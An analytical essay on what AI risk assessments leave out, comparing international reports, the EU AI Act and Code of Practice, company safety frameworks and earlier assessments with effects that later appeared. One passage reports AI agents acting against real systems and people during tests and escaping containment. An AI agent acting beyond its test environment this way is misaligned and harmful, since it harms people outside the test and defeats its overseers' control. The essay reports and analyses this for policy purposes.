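Before 2008, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the IMF both looked at the whole financial system. The BIS warned repeatedly that markets were underestimating risk, while the IMF was mostly reassuring. Their scopes were similarly wide, so something else must explain the difference, and the groupthink that Lamdany and Wagner found at the IMF is a plausible explanation. But the bodies that Besley and Hennessy credit with warnings looked at the whole system, while the risk managers who lost sight of it worked on parts of it. A wide scope may therefore help people notice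 a systemic risk without being enough on its own.

Comparing countries can also show that an explanation is too simple. Four of the ten members of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission dissented from its main report. Three of them argued that it focused too much on American regulation and politics, which could not easily explain why banks also failed in European countries with different rules. Similarly, if banks with narrow risk assessments survived the crisis in some countries but collapsed in others, narrow assessments cannot be the only cause of the collapses.

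The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high. Onagawa shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. At Fukushima Daiichi, the main buildings stood at most 13 metres above the sea, and the four worst-hit reactors stood at only 10 metres. The designers of both plants had considered tsunamis, but they had prepared for waves of different heights. Assessing more kinds of hazard would not have corrected the low estimate of tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi.

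The Lewis review is useful because Lewis and colleagues finished it before Three Mile Island, without knowing which of the study's omissions would matter. Their conclusions are milder than those of investigators who write after a disaster. They found serious gaps in the study but could not say whether filling them would raise or lower its estimate of the risk.

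## What do today's AI assessments leave out?

Lewis and colleagues could check the Reactor Safety Study for omissions because it was one document with one scope. AI has no single assessment like that. International panels, legislators, companies and researchers each assess part of the subject, and an effect that one of them leaves out may fall within another's scope or within no one's. Finding out which requires comparing the effects that each of them lists.

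### Two international reports

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one of the two broadest reviews of AI risk and co-chairs the other. The older review, the *International AI Safety Report*, began after governments met for an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Its first full edition (Bengio, 2025) was the work of 96 experts. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, has a narrower scope. It focuses on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and has 8 chapters on particular risks, down from 13.

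| Group of risks | Chapters in 2025 | Chapters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

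Most of the cuts were to chapters on systemic risks. All four chapters on malicious use survived in some form, but five of the six on systemic risks were removed, and only one new one was added. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. That definition is too broad to explain the cuts, and would probably include a flood of insurance appeals.

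The 2026 edition states in a footnote that its scope is narrower, and gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition also addressed. The footnote does not mention the earlier edition's chapters on the research divide or on market concentration and single points of failure. The market concentration chapter, which covered the danger of organisations all relying on one supplier, is gone, though in a foreword India's technology minister lists concentration of power among the 2026 edition's topics.

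Bengio and colleagues give sensible reasons for the change. They expect rigorous analysis to be most valuable at the frontier, where they think scientific understanding is most limited. They also want to complement other assessments of AI's broader effects, including the work of the United Nations' new scientific panel.

That panel had no members while they were writing. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and the panel first met on 3 March. Bengio and colleagues therefore left topics to a panel whose choices nobody could yet know, although Bengio later became one of its two chairs.

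The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) covers most of these topics. It has sections on the small number of organisations that train advanced models and on the gap between countries that can shape AI and those that can only use it. It discusses privacy mainly in terms of surveillance and companion apps that collect intimate data. Its discussion of bias focuses on how badly models serve speakers of most languages. In Tigrinya, for example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

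The UN panel covers some topics in much less detail than the International AI Safety Report did. The 2025 edition of that report has 11 pages on the environment. The panel's chapter on security, systems and the environment has one paragraph on the subject, though it does mention that rebound effects may cancel out efficiency gains. Copyright gets only a passing mention. The panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects, possibly including the environment, so some of this detail may return.

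Military AI is the clearest omission from the two reports. The General Assembly limited the United Nations panel to non-military matters, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons and any military side of chemical and biological risks. Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks by state-linked groups, but neither edition of their report has a chapter on military uses. Armed forces may well assess these systems themselves, but outsiders have little chance of checking whether those assessments cover effects on civilians.

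Both reports also concentrate on general-purpose AI. The best evidence of a joint effect so far comes from pymetrics, whose hiring models did nothing but score applicants on games. Such models are outside both the scope of Bengio and colleagues' report and what the UN panel calls its main topic.

The UN panel aims to cover only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. It acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how individual people's use of AI adds up to effects on society, and that existing studies capture snapshots rather than the cumulative course of events. The panel is considering further briefs, including ones on AI in legal systems and in financial markets. A brief on how courts use AI could still miss the appeals model, because the courts in that example receive more cases but don't use AI themselves.

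### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that offers them one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow the code meet the duties it covers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers systemic risk.

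Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for further risks. They start by listing the risks the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on examples in an appendix, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, animal welfare, economic security and the concentration of power. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic and stem from their model.

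This second part of the process filters the listed risks. The Code takes its essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the AI Act, whose definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could therefore list environmental damage, decide that older models cause just as much of it, and not assess it further. The four specified risks skip this filter and face stricter rules afterwards. The developer must define measurable levels of danger for them, but may use different criteria for other risks if levels are unsuitable.

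Hacker and colleagues describe the result as a compromise. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to focus on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to fundamental rights, where harm might be more likely and more immediate but harder for companies to put a monetary value on. Hacker and colleagues accept that discrimination and environmental harm can still be considered under the wider list, but doubt that developers will do so in practice. They also criticise the Act's requirement that a risk have an impact on the EU market, which suits a financial crisis better than a loss of dignity or damage to the climate.

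In the experiments on omitted causes, people underrated whatever had no heading of its own, which gives some support to their doubts. However, the European Commission's Code gives developers much stronger prompts than the heading "all other problems" gave the students. It names dozens of examples and sources of risk, and recommends literature reviews, records of past incidents, expert panels and interviews with the public.

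Some of the prompts are particularly useful for identifying joint effects. Under the Code, signatories have to consider how many businesses and people use the model, how it interacts with other AI systems, and whether one harm could set off others. They are also expected to take current adoption rates into account when they identify risks. A developer whose model ran in every hospital could notice a surge in insurance appeals long before any one hospital did. But if the hospitals used models from five developers, each developer would see about a fifth of the surge. In either case, the filter would probably remove the backlog from consideration.

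The Code's scope also changes over time. The Act presumes a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that a model can then stop being classed as a systemic risk because a rival releases a better one, even though its own risks and users stay the same.

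Another possible gap lies between two EU laws. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess risks such as illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. When a company builds an AI model into one of these services, the AI Act presumes this assessment is enough, unless significant risks that it does not cover emerge and are identified. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if the company assesses the model and the platform together. A popular search engine may show millions of people a false answer that a chatbot would have given to one person.

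### Uses, research and escaped agents

Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. It also requires that people be told when some other systems, such as chatbots, are AI. It leaves most other systems unregulated and, like the UN panel, excludes purely military ones.

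This approach can miss a cross-sector effect because the law classifies a system by where people use it, and the harm may appear somewhere else. If the hospitals in the example were European, a court that used AI to help interpret the law would be using a high-risk system, but a hospital that used AI to write appeals to that court probably would not be, even if the appeals overwhelmed the court.

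Article 2 of the Act also exempts AI that exists solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In 2026 these provisions became the subject of a dispute about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In July two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs.

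By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act did not apply to this testing because of the research exemption, according to "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

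The exemption makes sense if a test affects only the people running it. If an agent escapes and harms people the testers never meant to involve, the law has to treat the event either as research that went wrong or as real-world use. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so it cannot determine what the Act covers.

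Most other governments have weaker rules for model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier model developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

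Where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on the organisations that buy, deploy or host AI, which are the least able to see the combined effect of many organisations using it. The developer may know how many customers use its model and for what, but usually has no legal duty to check for such effects. Prohibitions also target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so regulators often have to wait until harm occurs.

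### The companies' own frameworks

Developers also decide for themselves which dangers to look for. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable, and most of the commitments in them are voluntary. The table compares the main categories in the 2025 versions from three leading developers: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

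| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Under study | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes |

The companies disagreed most about manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, intending to deal with it by other means, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September. Any company that follows the EU's Code has to assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out, so an outside rule can fill gaps in a company's framework.

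None of the three frameworks had a category for unemployment, environmental damage or overloaded public institutions, partly because companies use them to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to build or release. A company can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but it can't run a similar test for a backlog in the courts, because that depends on how many people use the model and how everyone else responds.

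The frameworks also set a high threshold for severity. OpenAI's framework covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a million patients each waited another month for treatment, they might suffer a great deal in total without any single event that met such a threshold.

### What developers report measuring

A wide mandate achieves little if nobody measures the effects it covers. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Bernd Stahl and colleagues, 2023) examined 38 assessments drawn from 181 documents and found some agreement between them, but no settled view of what an assessment should contain. The review predates most of today's rules and the release of far more capable models, so it is mainly useful as history.

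*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* contains a larger and more recent count. It covers developers' release reports for 186 models, plus 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers searched for these between July and October 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 3 in seven categories: 0 if it did not mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for concrete results with few details of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results. They adjusted the criteria for environmental and financial costs, where developers report resources used rather than test results.

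The study gives average scores for each quarter. Weighting these by the number of models released produces the following averages for the 186 release reports.

| Category | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.72 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 |
| Privacy | 0.28 |
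| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 0.12 |

The average score for every subject is below 1, so the typical report contained less than a vague mention of each. Only about 8% of the release reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content.

In the same quarterly figures, environmental reporting fell from an average of 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025. Some of this drop could be due to new developers who never reported environmental impacts, but the researchers also found declines when they followed individual companies. Meta, for example, published detailed evaluations of bias with its earlier models but only vague statements with its most recent one. However, average reporting on bias in the third quarter of 2025 was the best in more than two years.

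Outside evaluations scored much better, averaging 2.64, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The researchers found many of these sources by searching for the categories they were scoring, and a paper about bias will describe its tests for bias in more detail than a developer's release report, which covers everything about a model. Outsiders also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, and without the developer's help they cannot measure some things, such as how much electricity training took or what the data workers earned.

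The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers to find out why so much was missing. Some gaps exist because the field lacks good methods for evaluating privacy risks or working conditions. Others are a matter of choice. One interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another described the environment as "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are, but the environmental figures are consistent with them, since developers evidently knew how to report environmental effects in 2022.

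The scores measure how much developers disclosed, not how well they tested. If a company ran an excellent privacy evaluation but kept it confidential, its report would score 0. A report could also score 3 for clearly describing a poor test.

The study takes its seven categories from an earlier classification, which also has a level for effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality, jobs and the concentration of authority. The researchers excluded that whole level because such effects depend on how people deploy a model and developers can rarely assess them beforehand. Their reason is sound, but it means that the study, which found many social evaluations missing, did not check for systemic effects at all. The researchers also excluded joint reports with safety testers on subjects such as biological weapons.

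### Stated and unstated exclusions

An exclusion is easiest to deal with if its author states it and names somebody else who will cover the subject. Bengio and colleagues did this for the environment and privacy, and the UN panel took up both subjects within five months. The UN panel is just as open about excluding military AI, but it names nobody else to cover it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* says it leaves out society-level effects and suggests that later researchers connect the properties of models to their effects on society.

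The low scores in release reports are harder to interpret. When a developer writes nothing about energy use, a reader cannot tell whether it took no measurements, disliked the results or never considered the question. The Code's filter could create similar uncertainty if a developer does not explain why it dropped a risk from its longer list. But signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on how they assessed each model, so the regulator can ask about what was left out.

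The backlog of appeals shows how an effect can slip between lists that all look reasonable. The table gives the closest heading in each.

| List | Closest heading | Why the backlog would probably be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Labour market impacts | No chapter on pressure on institutions |
| UN panel | Access to justice | Concerned with people harmed by AI decisions |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks to critical sectors | Not specific to the most advanced models |
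| AI Act's high-risk uses | AI that assists courts | The hospital uses the AI, not the court |
| Company frameworks | None | Too gradual, and not testable on one model |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Society-level effects | Openly out of scope |

Only the last of these plainly says that it excludes this kind of effect. The others never mention it, and their readers would have no particular reason to ask about it.

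## Did earlier AI assessments miss effects that later appeared?

The backlog of appeals is invented, so leaving it off a list does no harm to anyone. AI's own record is a better test, because several real effects have appeared since experts wrote the first large assessments of general-purpose models. Someone who read those assessments first could pick effects that made them look foolish or wise, so it is fairer to settle on the effects beforehand. By late 2026 people were arguing about these four:

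- machine-written submissions that burden courts, journals and the volunteers who maintain free software
- electricity demand and prices near data centres
- fewer openings for people at the start of their careers
- volunteer communities that closed.

In each case the effect comes from many separate users or companies, few of whom would notice their own contribution.

### Machine-written submissions

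Language models can move work from the writer to the reader, because they make documents easier to write without making them easier to check. One example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI text and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. But AI also helped curl in autumn 2025, when a researcher who used AI tools sent in findings that led to about 50 fixes.

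The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material an AI made up, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025, which is very few compared with the number of cases courts handle. But the database does not count accurate filings, which the appeals model would produce in large numbers.

Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary*, estimated from changes in word choice that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The estimate doesn't show whether this use added to reviewers' workload, and a model that tidies up a good paper may even save them time.

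### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would more than double their consumption by 2030. Companies tend to build them close together, so their share of local electricity use can be much larger than their global share.

Economists disagree about how demand from data centres affects electricity prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. But *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand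 grew more. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so extra customers can lower everyone's share of it.

Both findings could be right, because new demand can lower bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them when capacity runs short. Wiser and colleagues' data end before PJM's higher payments began.

### Early-career hiring

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. After allowing for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers could see this pattern only because ADP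 serves so many employers.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had changed neither, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Workers reported saving only about 3% of their time.

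The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly measured what happened to people who already had jobs, up to 2024, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed young American workers until mid-2025. If employers keep their staff but hire fewer beginners, average pay and hours will barely move. The decline among young Americans may also have other causes. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, although the decline remained when the researchers left those firms out. The evidence that the decline is real is fairly good, but it does not establish how much of it AI caused.

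### Volunteer communities

Hobbyists decompile video games, rebuilding the source code from the finished product, to fix old games, move them to new machines or preserve them. Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked their progress, announced on 15 October 2026 that the site was shutting down. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter as explaining that decompiling even a medium-sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that recent models had made it far quicker. Some people used AI to finish projects that others had started, then released their own versions without contributing anything back. Encounter said the progress bars that had once motivated volunteers had become "a hollow numbers game".

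The closure is a small event. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site dated only from 2024 and closed only its public index. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) adds that the site will keep its records of existing projects. In *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, McClure (2026) writes that some other decompilation communities have given up altogether. But hobbyists are now decompiling more games than ever, which has helped people who want to play old games on new machines and hurt people who enjoyed working on those games with others.

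Better statistical evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where volunteers answer programmers' questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024) that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT.

### What assessors wrote beforehand

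OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran. The card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), covers 12 areas of risk. More than 50 outside experts helped to identify the risks, including specialists in law, education and economics as well as weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that the card was not comprehensive and that its way of choosing experts probably favoured risks already "top of mind" among academics and AI firms.

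OpenAI's GPT-4 system card lists job losses and falling wages as possible effects but does not estimate either or single out young workers. OpenAI planned to study the effects later through experiments and surveys. The card does not mention electricity, the burden of extra submissions or the future of volunteer communities. Its closest warning is that false text from models could make people doubt information in general.

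Yet OpenAI did warn that if several banks relied on GPT-4 to think about economic risks, their decisions might become correlated and create a danger that had not existed before. It also asked forecasters whether releasing the model would speed up a race between AI companies, and the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. An assessment of a single model can therefore include systemic effects if the assessors ask about them.

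A year later Yoshua Bengio chaired the 75 experts who produced the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Their brief was wider, and the report had six sections on systemic risks, though they did not aim to assess every effect on society. They examined the labour market in some detail, citing an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and evidence that freelance writers and editors had already lost work and income to ChatGPT. They considered how effects might differ between high and low earners and between rich and poor countries, but not between beginners and experienced staff.

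The experts also assessed electricity demand. They calculated that the largest training runs of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours each. If that figure tripled every year, a single run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours, more than half of what all US data centres consumed in 2022. But this discussion was in a section on the environment, and it went on to cover carbon emissions and water, not other customers' bills. The section's heading may have led the experts to focus on some consequences of the demand and overlook others.

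The experts also mentioned lawyers who had relied on a model's false citations and suffered "severe professional consequences". They treated this as a product failing its users, and did not discuss the judges and opposing lawyers who had to check the filings.

The January 2025 edition, which Bengio also chaired, kept chapters on the labour market and the environment but had none on burdened institutions or volunteer communities. In the table, "assessed" means the assessors gave evidence about an effect's size or likelihood, and "named" means they only mentioned it. The last column shows only which subjects had a chapter, so a subject without one could still have been mentioned.

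| Effect | GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Interim report, 2024 | Bengio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of machine-written submissions | Absent | Absent | No chapter |
| Electricity demand | Absent | Assessed | Within the environment chapter |
| Electricity prices | Absent | Absent | No chapter |
| Job losses in general | Named | Assessed | Labour chapter |
| Early-career hiring | Absent | Absent | No separate chapter |
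| Decline of volunteer communities | Absent | Absent | No chapter |

### Was scope the cause?

Without any forecasting, the assessors could have listed the burden that machine-written submissions place on the people who receive them, because it had already appeared before GPT-4's release. In December 2022, Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because thousands of them were overwhelming the volunteers who checked quality. On 20 February 2023, three weeks before the release, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories after a flood of machine-written ones. These incidents stand out in hindsight, but in early 2023 they were only two of hundreds of anecdotes.

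Neither document's scope excluded the burden. OpenAI could have added a thirteenth area, and the 2024 experts already had a group of systemic risks that it would have fitted. The omission therefore looks more like the missing branches in the car experiment than like a deliberate boundary. The effect on early-career hiring was missed for a different reason. The labour market was within the 2024 experts' scope and they looked at it closely, but they did not divide workers in the way that later turned out to matter. A wider scope would not have corrected that, but a labour economist might have, by asking which workers would be affected.

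Electricity demand is the best evidence for a wider scope. The 2024 experts covered the environment and found the growth in demand, while OpenAI, which was assessing one model, did not. But the experts also had another year of evidence, and others were tracking demand too. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency warned that electricity use by data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies might double by 2026. Energy agencies measure electricity use, but no comparable body counts bad submissions or abandoned hobby projects, which may be why those effects went unnoticed for longer.

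These four effects are not enough to estimate how often assessors miss systemic effects. The 2024 experts entirely missed two of them, the submissions and the volunteer communities. Even if the four were a random sample of all AI's systemic effects, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The sample is not random, because the list contains only effects that people noticed. The documents are also not independent, since many of the same people worked on the interim report and the 2025 edition.

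However, a few cases are enough to show that a broad international panel can miss effects that a single company's assessment leaves out, and that a company's assessment of one model can include joint effects.

### Underestimates of things that were in scope

Assessors can omit an effect by never asking about it, or they can ask about it and give too low an answer. Widening the scope does not prevent this second error, an underestimate. AI forecasts contain many underestimates because forecasters answer exact questions that someone can score later.

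In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Models reached that standard in July 2025. The institute published its first results on the forecasts' accuracy in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

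*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Some of Todd's own forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
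| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

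Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts for the two tests were even further off. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he attributes much of his own error to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If misjudging this trend caused most of the errors in the table, the forecasters made one large mistake rather than five separate ones, and the table reflects less badly on them than it seems to.

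Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo had helped to write. They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and they raised this estimate to roughly 75% in July 2026. Even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, according to Todd.

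Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This is consistent with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Experts can therefore be right about the overall effect while missing an effect on a smaller group.

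The assessments also contain underestimates. Bengio added a note to the 2025 edition because OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, after the experts had finished writing. The model had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. Abstract reasoning was clearly within the scope of an assessment of advanced AI.

Even an assessment with a wider scope can miss effects because of underestimates like these. Suppose the 2024 experts had included volunteer communities and asked about people who decompile games. They considered AI agents particularly unreliable at tasks with many steps, and rebuilding a game is such a task, so they would probably have rated the risk as low. That would have been correct for the models of 2024. The flood of submissions did not depend on further progress, because the models of 2022 could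 already write a plausible story or a bad answer to a programming question. A wider scope might have been enough to catch that effect.

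## When is a narrow scope the right choice?

Every risk assessment has to leave some subjects out, so an omission does not by itself show that the assessors chose badly. For example, OpenAI could easily have added a paragraph on machine-written submissions to its GPT-4 system card in 2023, but the same was true of hundreds of other subjects, and no team can investigate hundreds of subjects properly. Environmental lawyers have argued about how much an assessment should cover since the United States adopted its National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1970.

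### What assessors gain from a narrow scope

The most obvious advantage of a narrow scope is that assessors can test for one harm more thoroughly. Suppose the hospitals that use the appeals model have 400 hours for testing, that checking a letter takes an hour, and that one letter in 100 contains a dangerous medical error. If they spend all their time on accuracy, they can check 400 letters, and the chance that they find no dangerous error is 1.8%. If they divide the time equally among ten kinds of harm, they can check only 40 letters for accuracy, and that chance rises to 67%. The wider assessment covers more harms, but it will probably miss the one that hurts the hospitals' own patients most directly.

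Assessors also do better work on things they can observe. The hospitals can read every letter, but before the launch they can't measure an effect that depends on decisions nine other hospitals and several insurers haven't made yet. With a wider scope, they could list the ways insurers might react, but they still wouldn't know which to expect. Similarly, an AI developer can test how often its model invents court cases, but it has no such test for how many lawsuits its rivals' customers will file. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its second edition partly because its authors expected to contribute most at the frontier of AI.

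A narrow scope can also be right when it limits the assessment to problems the assessor can act on. If the hospitals find errors in the letters, they can fix the model or postpone the launch, but they cannot hire more reviewers for an insurer that has too few.

Narrow claims are also easier to hold someone to. If the hospitals state that fewer than 1% of letters contain a medical error, a patient with a bad letter can ask how they know. Nobody can say what would disprove a claim that the model's effects on insurance and the courts are "acceptable".

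### The railway in Utah

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far an environmental assessment must reach. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, assessed the effects of building and running the line, including damage to wetlands and wildlife. It also recognised that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either because it had no authority over them.

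The Board did publish an estimate that the extra oil could add between 0.04% and 0.1% to the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The upper figure is about what Sweden emits. The Board approved the railway in December 2021. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because it found that the Board should have studied drilling and refining more closely.

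All eight justices who took part in the Supreme Court's decision thought the appeals court was wrong. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for a majority of five gives two main reasons. First, courts should defer to an agency about how far to follow indirect effects, as long as it draws a reasonable and "manageable" line. Second, NEPA concerns the project under review. Pollution from the railway counts even if a river carries it many miles. But if the railway leads someone else to drill a well, the Board need not study the well's effects, even if it could foresee them. The majority thought this especially clear because other agencies regulate wells and refineries.

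Kavanaugh also describes the problems that wide scopes had caused. He writes that demanding courts had led agencies to write ever longer statements to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that opponents had used the law to fight even wind and solar farms. Construction of the Utah railway still had not begun more than three years after its approval. Congress had already responded to similar concerns in 2023 by limiting these statements to 150 pages and two years.

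These drawbacks are real, but the opinion does not estimate how much of the delay wide scopes caused, or what harm they had prevented. A narrow scope evidently does not guarantee a short report. The Board's statement left out a full analysis of drilling and refining, yet the majority counted more than 3,600 pages. Justice Sotomayor counted a 600-page report plus appendices and replies to comments.

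Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, agreed with the result for a different reason. In her view, NEPA exists to improve decisions, so an agency has to study an effect only if it could act on what it learned. Railways must carry any customer's goods on reasonable request, so the Board could not reject the line because of what other people would do with the oil. She added that an agency with more power to prevent an effect has a greater duty to consider it. One Board member had argued that the Board could refuse the line, particularly because the railway's "entire purpose" was to increase oil production.

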